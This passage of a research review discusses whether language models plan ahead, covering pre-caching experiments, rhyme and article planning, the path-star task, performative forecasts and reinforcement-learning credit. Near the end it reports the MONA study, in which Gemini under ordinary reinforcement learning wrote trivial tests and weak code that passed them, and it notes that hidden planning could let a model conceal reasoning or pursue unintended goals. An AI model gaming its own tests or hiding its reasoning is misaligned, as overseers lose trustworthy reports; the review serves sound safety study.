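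They first built a task that a small network can hardly do without pre-caching. At each position n, a two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ and the result of a coin toss that comes up heads with probability p. It has to output

yₙ = xₙ on tails

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) on heads

The sine of the current number is never useful at the current position. But if the network's lower layer computes it anyway, the upper layer at a later position only has to add up ten stored values, instead of computing ten sines at once.

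| Chance of heads | Error with ordinary training | Error with myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The errors are averages divided by the chance of heads, so a network that always answered zero would score 1.26. Ordinary training solved the task and myopic training mostly failed. Linear probes, simple regressions used to read a quantity from the activations, found the current sine in the lower layer of the ordinary network. With heads at 1%, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine, but the ordinary network still learned to prepare for the rare case when one does.

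Multiplication gave a more natural example. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, it got 99% of products right with ordinary training and 26% with myopic training. With the eight-digit number first, the scores were much closer, at 51% and 41%. They then padded five-digit numbers with zeros, which are trivial to predict. The padding improved the ordinary network, presumably because it used those positions to work on the product. The myopic network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Myopic training doesn't reward using the zeros' positions for later digits, and the longer input may also make the relevant digits harder to find.

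### The gap in language models of different sizes

Language needed much less preparation, at least in a small model. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Version | Loss (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, but reading the ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
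| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training. The difference, 0.12, is the myopia gap, so the myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit. Most of what the ordinary model uses from earlier positions seems to be breadcrumbs, which are features that already helped predict the next token at those positions.

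The gap could in principle be small even if the ordinary model prepares a lot, because without preparation its later predictions might get much worse while its current ones improved by nearly as much. The version that reads the ordinary model's activations tests for this. It can use all its computation to predict the next token because the ordinary model has already done any preparation. It improved the loss by only 0.02, so the ordinary model was giving up very little accuracy on the next token.

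The experimenters also trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters by both methods, and the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They published these results only as graphs. They did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from models that had already finished ordinary training. The myopic versions inherited features from that training, which could make the gap look smaller than it is. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so there was little later text to prepare for.

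The post by janus reports a similar trend from informal experiments at the company Conjecture. The team trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers from scratch, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopia reduced performance very little at the smallest size and more at the larger ones. But the team published no figures, and janus warns readers not to treat the runs as strong evidence.

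A growing gap would make myopic training less attractive as a safety measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything they compute at a position is directed at the next token. But their predictions would be worse, especially in the large models where safety matters most. We can't tell from these graphs how large the gap would be in today's largest models, because even 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

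A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* compared pre-caching to the way computer processors guess what a program will do next and start on the work before they know. If the guess is wrong, the work is wasted. The commenter suggested that this might partly explain why small changes to a prompt can affect a model's answer so much. A prompt that makes clear what is coming would let the model prepare the right things. The experiments above do not test this, but one would expect this kind of effect if capacity is limited.

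### Where the training signal for a feature comes from

A model may also compute a feature at a position where it is useless because the same feature is useful at another position. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls this circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns to detect something that helps predict the next token in one place, it will tend to detect the same thing elsewhere. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model might recall the city every time the tower is mentioned because the city is sometimes the next word. It could learn to do this without any gradient from later tokens.

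Rofin and colleagues split the whole gradient into three parts for any feature at a given position. The direct part comes from the next token and the pre-cached part comes from later tokens, and both pass through the activations that contain the feature. The shared part reaches the parameters by routes that bypass those activations.

A small puzzle shows what pre-caching adds. A text begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, including "A". The rest of the text repeats whichever token most often followed "A" in the random part. To solve this, the lower layer of a two-layer network has to mark every token that comes directly after an "A", so that the upper layer can count them. Myopic networks could not learn the puzzle, even with shared parameters, because the mark did not help any position predict its own next token.

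The same analysis helps explain why the Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues trained such a model and separated the squares that affect which moves are currently legal from those that don't. The direct signal helped the model represent the first group, but its effect on the second was indistinguishable from zero. The model learned the second group less reliably, from the pre-cached and shared signals. This result comes from a single training run and a sample of squares and turns, but it fits both halves of the earlier finding, since the model represents more of the board than the next move requires but represents the irrelevant squares less well.

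Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer networks on simple children's stories and found a much larger gap between myopic and ordinary training than in GPT-2. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Both kinds of network represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well, so simple syntax does not seem to need pre-caching. The ordinarily trained network did rely on pre-caching to represent how far into a story a passage came.

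The two groups blocked the gradient at different points, which may partly explain the gap of 0.76 in such a tiny network, despite the finding that pre-caching matters mainly in larger models. In the GPT-2 experiments, the loss at a later position could still train how the network reads earlier activations. The method that Rofin and colleagues describe blocks much of this signal too. Their networks also had fewer layers and a short training run. The size of a myopia gap therefore depends on the details of the test as well as on the model and the text.

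They could not retrain a large model, so they examined Gemma 2, an already trained Google model with two billion parameters. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. They then divided the total change at later tokens by the change at the next token, which roughly measures how much the feature contributes to later predictions relative to the next one. Features with extremely high or low ratios were often related to programming code or to the formal structure of the text. It makes sense that code would need preparation, since a program may open a bracket long before closing it.

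They then trained a simple predictor to guess tokens up to five places further ahead from Gemma's activations. If pre-caching made this possible, the predictor should have relied on the features that mainly affect later tokens. Instead, it relied more on features that mainly affect the next one. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result is a correlation at one layer, over a short distance, and the predictor could use only linearly encoded information, so it does not rule out longer or more complicated preparation. But it does show that researchers cannot infer pre-caching just because they can read an upcoming token in a model's activations.

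### When the true answer hides the need to plan

Teacher forcing removes the reward for steering, and it can also weaken the reward for planning. For example, a training text might describe a maze in which several corridors lead away from the start but only one reaches the exit, and then list the steps of the correct route. The first step is hard to predict because the model has to work out which corridor leads to the exit. After that, the model only has to follow the corridor that the true text has already revealed, so every later step is easy. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* argues that a model can learn such shortcuts from the revealed part of an answer and then fail when it has to produce the whole answer itself.

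The gradient from later tokens does not solve this problem. It would reward working out the route in advance if that made the later steps easier to predict, but the shortcut already predicts them well. Only the loss on the first step rewards finding the exit, and a partial method for finding it may help as little as a partial method for factoring.

One remedy is to train the model to predict several tokens at once, without seeing the true ones in between. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a small path-finding transformer and argues that a loss on a token further ahead leads gradient descent to a solution that next-token training cannot find. The proof applies to a simplified network and a particular kind of graph, so it does not show that next-token training can never produce planning.

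*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained with each kind of loss by measuring how much information the computation on a prompt contains about later tokens. On a grammar task, this information declined steadily for tokens further ahead. On a task that required finding long paths, it stayed comparatively high, even in the model trained only to predict the next token.

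## Evidence of planning ahead in trained models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that evidence of planning requires more than being able to read a future token from a model's activations. For example, if a model prints the even numbers in order, a probe could read its next several outputs from its activations, but printing them takes no planning. They set two conditions. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, and this representation causes it to produce the word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

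In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" anyway, so this is only forward planning. A model meets both conditions when changing its representation of the later word also changes what it writes before that word.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The simplest test of planning ahead uses English articles, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, a participant in an online discussion gave GPT-3 prompts that stopped just before an article. After a description of an orange predator from India, GPT-3 was more likely to write "a", as in "a tiger", and when the participant forced it to use "an", it continued with "Indian tiger". After a description of an orange great ape from Indonesia,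 it was split 55 to 45 between the two articles and wrote "orangutan" after either one. The participant thought the split reflected how often people write "a orangutan". The test was informal, and the prompts differed in several words, some of which might occur more often with "a".

Others objected that any good predictor must do this. Working out the noun lowers the loss on the article before it, just as working out Black's replies in chess lowers the loss on White's next move. The result therefore rules out cognitive myopia but not prediction myopia or consequence-blindness. A model that gave up accuracy on one token to make later ones easier to predict would be stronger evidence. One participant suggested looking for this at rare tokens that are usually followed by very predictable text.

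Hanna and Ameisen looked inside Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to study how they choose between "a" and "an" after prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All models usually chose "a" when it was correct. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. The smaller models also failed at a similar task with verbs. They could work out how many dogs remained but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

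In the largest model, the researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the article "an". Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", probably because a model can predict the more common article without first representing the noun.

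The "accountant" features might have favoured "an" only because the two words often occur together. To check, the researchers froze the model's other features so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. Their effect on "an" became much weaker, so the model seems to use an intermediate step that selects the article. However, adding the noun features in other contexts often made the model write the noun but seldom the article before it, so these features do not produce the right article by themselves.

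### The rabbit and the carrot

Some earlier evidence of planning inside networks came from games. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. So a network can learn to look ahead internally, but chess rewards this much more directly than most prose does.

Rhyming verse requires a writer to think about a word several tokens away. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had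 expected the model to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line differs from the fourth word onwards, so the plan had affected more than the rhyme. They also traced what led the model to write "like" in the original line and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons. This example therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

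In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. This changed the last word only when done at the line break. They then injected "green" or "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for instance, it wrote about "the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but does not rhyme. One line that Lindsey and colleagues list as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may partly represent the animal as well as the word.

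The 70% figure measures how well researchers can control the line, not how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the features. They also say their method explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are its successes. Claude had also been through post-training, so the experiment does not show whether text prediction alone produces such plans.

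### Rhymes in other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. They used a simpler method called steering. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", they calculated

s = 1.5 × (average activations for lines ending in "-ain" − average activations for lines ending in "-ick")

and added s to the model's activations at a single token at the end of the first line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, it preferred to end the line with "sun and rain".

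To check whether the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to fill in the word again. If the model had been writing towards "-ick", it should still choose an "-ick" word more often than chance, even though "brick" is no longer in the text, and all the models did. When the researchers steered a model to a new rhyme, its lines led up to that rhyme about as well as its ordinary lines led up to the original. The effects were generally stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning. In all 23 models, steering the answer to a question towards a different noun also changed the article before that noun.

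Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal and is already present at one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen, who also steered models towards new rhymes, found much less of it in Qwen3. The largest model they tested produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word of each line and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. It produced that rhyme about as often after the original line as after the line it had written under steering, so the new wording did not lead to the rhyme any better than the original wording did. Their tracing suggests that Qwen3 mostly works out the rhyme late, when the second line is near its end and the model looks back to the end of the first line to retrieve the sound it has to match.

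Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as a plan only if suppressing it removed the planned word, changed the next token, and changed at least one token in between. No feature met all three conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the last word.

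Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues mostly steered at the last word of the first line. This may change the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, which the model can use throughout the next line. The experiment therefore shows that the rhyme affects the middle of the line, but not that the model selected a final word before starting it. Intervening at the line break, as in the Claude experiment, gives better evidence that the word was selected early.

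Ma and Rui compared these two positions in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word, which came an average of eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, the line break contained much more information about that word than the tokens after it did. They did not find this pattern in ordinary text, where probes became steadily less accurate for tokens further ahead and, at eight tokens, were no better than guessing from word frequencies.

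The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though with only five pairs of prompts, the true figure could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, the same change had almost no effect, but changing the last word of the first line worked well. These two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it.

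Size alone therefore does not determine whether a model prepares a rhyme at the line break. Maar and colleagues could also steer the smaller, 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model at that position, so the difference may depend more on how Google builds and trains its models. In Gemma 3, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break.

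### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues found clearer signs of planning when the same small Gemma 2 model wrote code. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which is numbered 1 because programming languages often count from zero. After writing the name of the list, the model added a comma and then an instruction to sort by element 1. A feature for "1" was active before the comma, eight tokens before the model wrote the number. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma, and the program no longer sorted by the second element.

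The feature meets Nainani and colleagues' definition of planning, but it may also represent the request, since the task mentions the second element. They exclude cases where the planned token appears in the prompt, but a prompt can express the same idea in other words.

The model planned in some programming tasks and improvised in others, and sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next. The base version also planned, but less effectively, so instruction tuning seems to have refined an ability that text prediction had already produced.

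### The path-star task

As in the earlier maze example, seeing part of the correct route can remove the need to plan. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this with a simpler maze, the path-star task. Several branches of equal length lead away from a central point, and the goal is at the end of one. Each point has a number. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and gives the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them.

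Suppose there are five branches, the start is 10, the goal is 44, and the correct path is 10, 31, 8, 27, 44. In training, the model receives the correct numbers that come before the one it has to predict.

| Number to predict | Path already visible | Easiest method | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 10 | Guess among the five branches | 2.32 |
| 8 | 10, 31 | Find the connection that leads from 31 | 0 |
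| 27 | 10, 31, 8 | Find the connection that leads from 8 | 0 |
| 44 | 10, 31, 8, 27 | Find the connection that leads from 27 | 0 |

After the first step, the model never needs to use the goal's location. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

A model could find the first step by starting at 44 and tracing the path backwards to 27, 8 and 31. But this takes three lookups, and a mistake in any of them leads to the wrong branch. If each lookup had ten possible versions, only one of the 1,000 combinations would do better than guessing, so gradient descent would have almost no partial progress to build on.

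Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 examples until the networks reproduced the training paths perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, or one time in five with five branches and half the time with two. They had apparently memorised the first steps of the training paths. The failure occurred in a small transformer, in a GPT-2 model already trained on ordinary text, and in Mamba, which has a different architecture.

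To confirm that the networks used the shortcut, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step. In most settings, the networks then followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The researchers also trained networks to write the path backwards from the goal, so that each number required only one lookup. This greatly improved accuracy, and even networks trained from scratch could learn the task. These networks can therefore learn the backward method, but ordinary training on the forward task did not teach it to them.

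This differs from the more common criticism that small errors accumulate in next-token prediction. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. But software could check such a model's work and go back when it finds a mistake. In the path-star task, the model never learns to make a good first prediction, so there is no correct plan to recover.

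### Predicting several tokens at once

To block the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan propose hiding the correct path during training. They replaced it with identical placeholder tokens, so the network could not see the previous number and had to predict every number from the question alone. On some of the easier graphs, networks trained this way solved new examples. GPT-2 learned the later numbers first, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. In most settings, however, the task became too hard for the networks to learn even the training examples.

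Other researchers have looked for less drastic ways to train models to predict several future tokens. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) describes an earlier design in which separate parts of the network predict different future tokens at the same time. That design improved results mainly in programming. The paper's own method adds learnable tokens to the text and trains the network to predict further ahead from them.

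The original failure is easy to reproduce. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level results on graphs of several sizes. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that ordinary training fails even on a graph with nine points. His networks saw 100 million newly generated examples, so a lack of examples does not explain the failure.

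But Frydenlund found that small changes make the task learnable. In one experiment, he hid or replaced some of the earlier numbers in the path at random and otherwise trained the network as usual. If the network has to predict 8 when 31 is hidden, it can trace the path back from 44 in two lookups instead of three. This is an easier version of the problem it faces at the first step, so the network can learn the method in stages. Frydenlund argues that the original task is hard because it is so minimal, with no simpler parts to learn first.

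His results refute the claim that this task is beyond standard next-token training, but only for small graphs. The networks succeeded less often as he added branches or lengthened them. Some other researchers also made the task easier by generating new graphs for every training step. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) returned to the original 200,000 examples and tried training a network to predict its own later internal states. This seemed to help the network find a general solution from limited data, though the paper calls the result inconclusive.

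Nobody has shown how much this problem affects ordinary writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve a conflict using a backstory it has already read, without learning to plan the backstory before introducing the conflict. Its own stories would then contain arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings. Frydenlund points out that they did not test this experimentally.

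*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to simpler creative tasks. In one, a model has to name two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, but during training the model sees the first sibling when it predicts the second, so it can learn which siblings go together without planning around a parent.

The difference between articles and the path-star task may lie in how much a partial solution helps. Even a vague idea of the coming noun improves the prediction of "a" or "an", so a network can learn to anticipate the noun gradually. On the path-star task, a network that completes two of the three lookups still has to guess. Next-token training is therefore more likely to produce planning where a rough guess about the future is useful.

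### How far ahead the evidence reaches

The experiments that changed a model's internal plan tested planning over short distances. For articles, the planned word is usually the token after next. For rhymes and the sorting program, it is about eight tokens away, or roughly a line of verse. The models were also fairly small or old. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the largest open model had 70 billion parameters, so the results do not establish a limit on how far ahead current systems can plan.

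The evidence of planning over longer distances is less direct. Maar and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often rationalised those answers in their explanations. In such cases, the answer seems to shape the whole explanation, even though the model writes the explanation first. But the researchers supplied the bias in the prompt, so the model did not have to form the plan itself.

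All these plans concern the text. When Claude prepares to write "rabbit", it represents a word it will produce, not an effect the word will have on a reader. Poets often have a rhyme in mind when they start a line, so a model that predicts human verse would represent likely rhymes even if it were indifferent to the effects of its output. The couplet experiments are therefore compatible with consequence-blindness. Evidence of planning to affect the world would have to show that a model represents some outcome outside the text, such as what a reader will do, and that changing this representation changes what the model writes.

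The ability to plan text could still be useful to a system that had such aims. Nainani and colleagues warn that hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen3, and the mechanisms differed from task to task. This suggests that these models learn to plan piecemeal and have no general planner they could apply to any goal. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in models trained by reinforcement learning, because those models have to continue from their own earlier mistakes.

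## What changes when a model is trained on its own outputs

Text-prediction training encourages consequence-blindness only while the model's predictions cannot change the training text. That condition fails if a forecast affects the event it predicts. It also fails in reinforcement learning, where the model writes the text that the training program scores.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

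Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so forecasting a high probability of a run can cause one. Researchers call this performative prediction because the forecast can affect the event it describes. The classical theory of how to score forecasts excluded such cases by assuming that nobody involved can influence the predicted event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

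Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), an informal story about a prediction machine, led to a debate over whether such a machine would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Demski had in mind a machine trained by something like gradient descent, and one reader argued that such a machine would not learn this by default. The answer depends on whether training rewards the machine for influencing the outcomes it predicts.

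Suppose that announcing a probability q for some event makes its real probability

f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

Suppose that announcing a forecast of p gives an event a probability of 0.1 + 0.8p. If the forecaster announces 0.2, the event's probability becomes 0.26, so the forecast is wrong as soon as people hear it. Only a forecast of 0.5 stays accurate once announced, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point and treat it as the honest answer, because it matches what the forecaster believes after announcing it.

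Now suppose the forecaster wants the lowest expected cross-entropy loss, which is the same as the highest expected logarithmic score:

L(q) = −f(q) log q − (1 − f(q)) log(1 − q)

| Announced probability | Real probability | Expected loss (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

The honest forecast has a higher loss than any forecast near it. The loss is lowest at about 0.04 and, by symmetry, about 0.96, and both of these forecasts are inaccurate. This happens because the loss is the sum of entropy and divergence, and an announcement, unlike a prediction of existing text, can lower the entropy by making the event more predictable. Announcing 0.04 adds 0.07 of divergence but lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.39.

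### Where ordinary training settles

Gradient descent on recorded outcomes does not find the forecast with the lowest loss, because it treats each outcome as given. The average slope of the loss with respect to the forecaster's score for the event is then

q − f(q) = 0.2q − 0.1

At q = 0.4 this is −0.02, so a training step raises the forecast towards 0.5. A calculation that included the forecast's influence would add another term:

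q − f(q) − 0.8 × q(1 − q) × log(q/(1 − q))

At q = 0.4 the total is about +0.06, so a step would lower the forecast, away from the honest answer.

Retraining in rounds has the same result as gradient descent on recorded outcomes. When a forecaster announces a probability of 0.04, the event happens 13% of the time. After retraining, it announces 0.13, which makes the event 21% likely, and the next round raises that to 26%. After twenty rounds, it announces 0.495. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated gradient descent of this kind converges to a fixed point under suitable conditions. They also show that a prediction market comes close to a fixed point if every trader has little weight.

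Honest forecasts can still have bad effects. In the bank example, Oesterheld and colleagues use a formula with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining settles at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. In the second case, the newspaper correctly announces a likely bank run that its own forecasts helped cause. Training did not reward the newspaper for choosing that outcome, which depended only on where the forecasts began.

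A different scoring rule could in principle remove the incentive to mislead. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposed a simple class of rules that does so in a model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues found that if a forecast's influence on a yes-or-no event is bounded, then for any desired level of accuracy, some rule makes the best-scoring forecast at least that accurate. But the penalty for a given error must then vary enormously with the probability, such as between forecasts near 1/2 and near 2/3. They also found that with three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. How training handles a forecast's influence therefore matters more than the choice of loss.

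### Training on text that models wrote

Developers now train language models partly on text that earlier models wrote. As in the retraining example, the training text depends on earlier models' outputs, but each training step still treats that text as fixed. One commenter on the post by janus pointed out that the old and new models are distinct, so a model that predicts its predecessor's text is not predicting itself.

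janus worries about cases where the distinction is less clear. If a model recognises that it is producing the text, the correct prediction depends on what it predicts, and the training objective does not specify what it should do. janus reports that larger models often come to recognise this, because generated text gradually becomes unlike anything people wrote. Filtering model-written text out of the training data would not prevent that.

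Another commenter doubted that a base model would describe itself as a language model unless steered to do so, since training penalises such statements unless they occur in the training text. Other users reported the same experience as janus, but one could not share the outputs and nobody in the exchange offered a reproducible test, so the claim rests on anecdotes.

### A test for hidden incentives

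A developer can make training reward a model's influence again without changing the loss. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that improve their scores by changing their future data. Such changes can be harmless or useful. For example, a warning system should prevent the collision it predicts, even though this makes its forecast wrong. But a news recommender might raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

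The researchers call an incentive hidden if a learner does not respond to it even though doing so would improve performance. They built two small tests to find out which training methods keep incentives hidden. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will not vary at the next step. Predicting that high adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the next prediction easier.

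The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round. But an agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The experimenters trained agents to maximise only the current reward, so an agent passes the test if it defects.

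Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. The loss and the reward had not changed, but a learner that happened to invest in its future scored better later and was copied. A company that trained several versions of an assistant and kept the one users returned to most often would be adding a similar selection step by hand.

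A fault in the learning method can have the same effect without any selection. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action. If an agent mostly repeats its previous action, most of its cooperation follows cooperation, for a reward of 0, and most of its defection follows defection, for −0.5. This can make cooperation look about as good as defection. In three of five Q-learning runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though the experimenters set it to count only the current reward.

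Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This brought the results close to those of ordinary training in both tests, with some exceptions for small populations. The method did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner but also changed its users' interests faster and further. Because the simulation assumed that recommendations change users, it shows how a training method can exploit such an effect but does not measure the effect's size in real services.

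The test is meant to evaluate a learning method, so it is awkward to apply to a finished language model. In 2023, researchers discussed two ways of doing so. They could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. They could also train the model further on the game, rewarding only the current round, and see whether it cooperated anyway. Cooperation would be more worrying in that case, but the model might just be imitating the cooperative people in its training text. A capable model might also recognise the test, since its training text probably includes the paper. One participant suggested using an invented language, where imitation would help less.

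### How reinforcement learning credits early tokens

Reinforcement learning gives credit for later results directly. In text prediction, a training text x₁, x₂, …, x_N moves the parameters in the direction

∇log p(x₁) + ∇log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ∇log p(x_N | earlier tokens)

Here ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the parameters, so each term makes one token of the text more likely. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text y₁, y₂, …, y_N and the training program gives the finished text a reward R. The update, called the policy gradient, is

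(R − b) × [∇log p(y₁) + ∇log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + ∇log p(y_N | earlier tokens)]

where b is the average reward for that prompt. If the text earned more than average, the update makes every token in it more likely, including the first, and if it earned less, it makes every token less likely. A reward that arrives after 5,000 tokens therefore changes the probability of the first token.

Suppose a model can begin its answer to a maths problem by setting up an equation or by guessing a number. People do each half the time, and so does the base model. It reaches the right answer in 80% of cases after an equation and in 30% after a guess. Text prediction leaves the two probabilities alone, because they already match what people write. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average reward is 0.55, and the slope of the expected reward with respect to the score for the equation is

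0.5 × (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.125

Reinforcement learning therefore makes the model more likely to start with an equation, because starting that way leads to higher reward later. In text prediction, the losses on later tokens can train the computation at earlier positions, but they never reinforce the choice of an earlier token. The policy gradient does reinforce that choice, so training no longer encourages the model to choose tokens without regard to their consequences (consequence-blindness).

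The reward limits how far this credit extends. A reward for a right answer gives no credit for effects on a reader the following week. But an agent that edits files and runs programs before it is rewarded receives credit for effects outside its text. The policy gradient can also credit an output for its later effects without the trained model representing those effects. The model in the example could learn to start with an equation out of habit, without working out each time where it would lead.

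### Rewarding a step for its foreseen merit

Training that credits early steps for later rewards can teach a model to prepare a deception that benefits it later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), call this multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want, and the multi-step kind requires at least two steps that work together. The Google DeepMind team proposed preventing it by limiting what each step receives credit for.

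Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the choice at step i to maximise the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces everything after the first term with aᵢ, an overseer's estimate of how much this step will help later:

rᵢ + aᵢ

The overseer can look far ahead when judging a step, but does not see what the step actually led to. An agent can therefore learn long plans whose steps seem useful to the overseer. It gets no reward for a step that works only through a trick the overseer does not foresee.

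Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all expected the same output, and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but did much better on a separate set of thorough tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also used the reward for the code to train the model's test writing.

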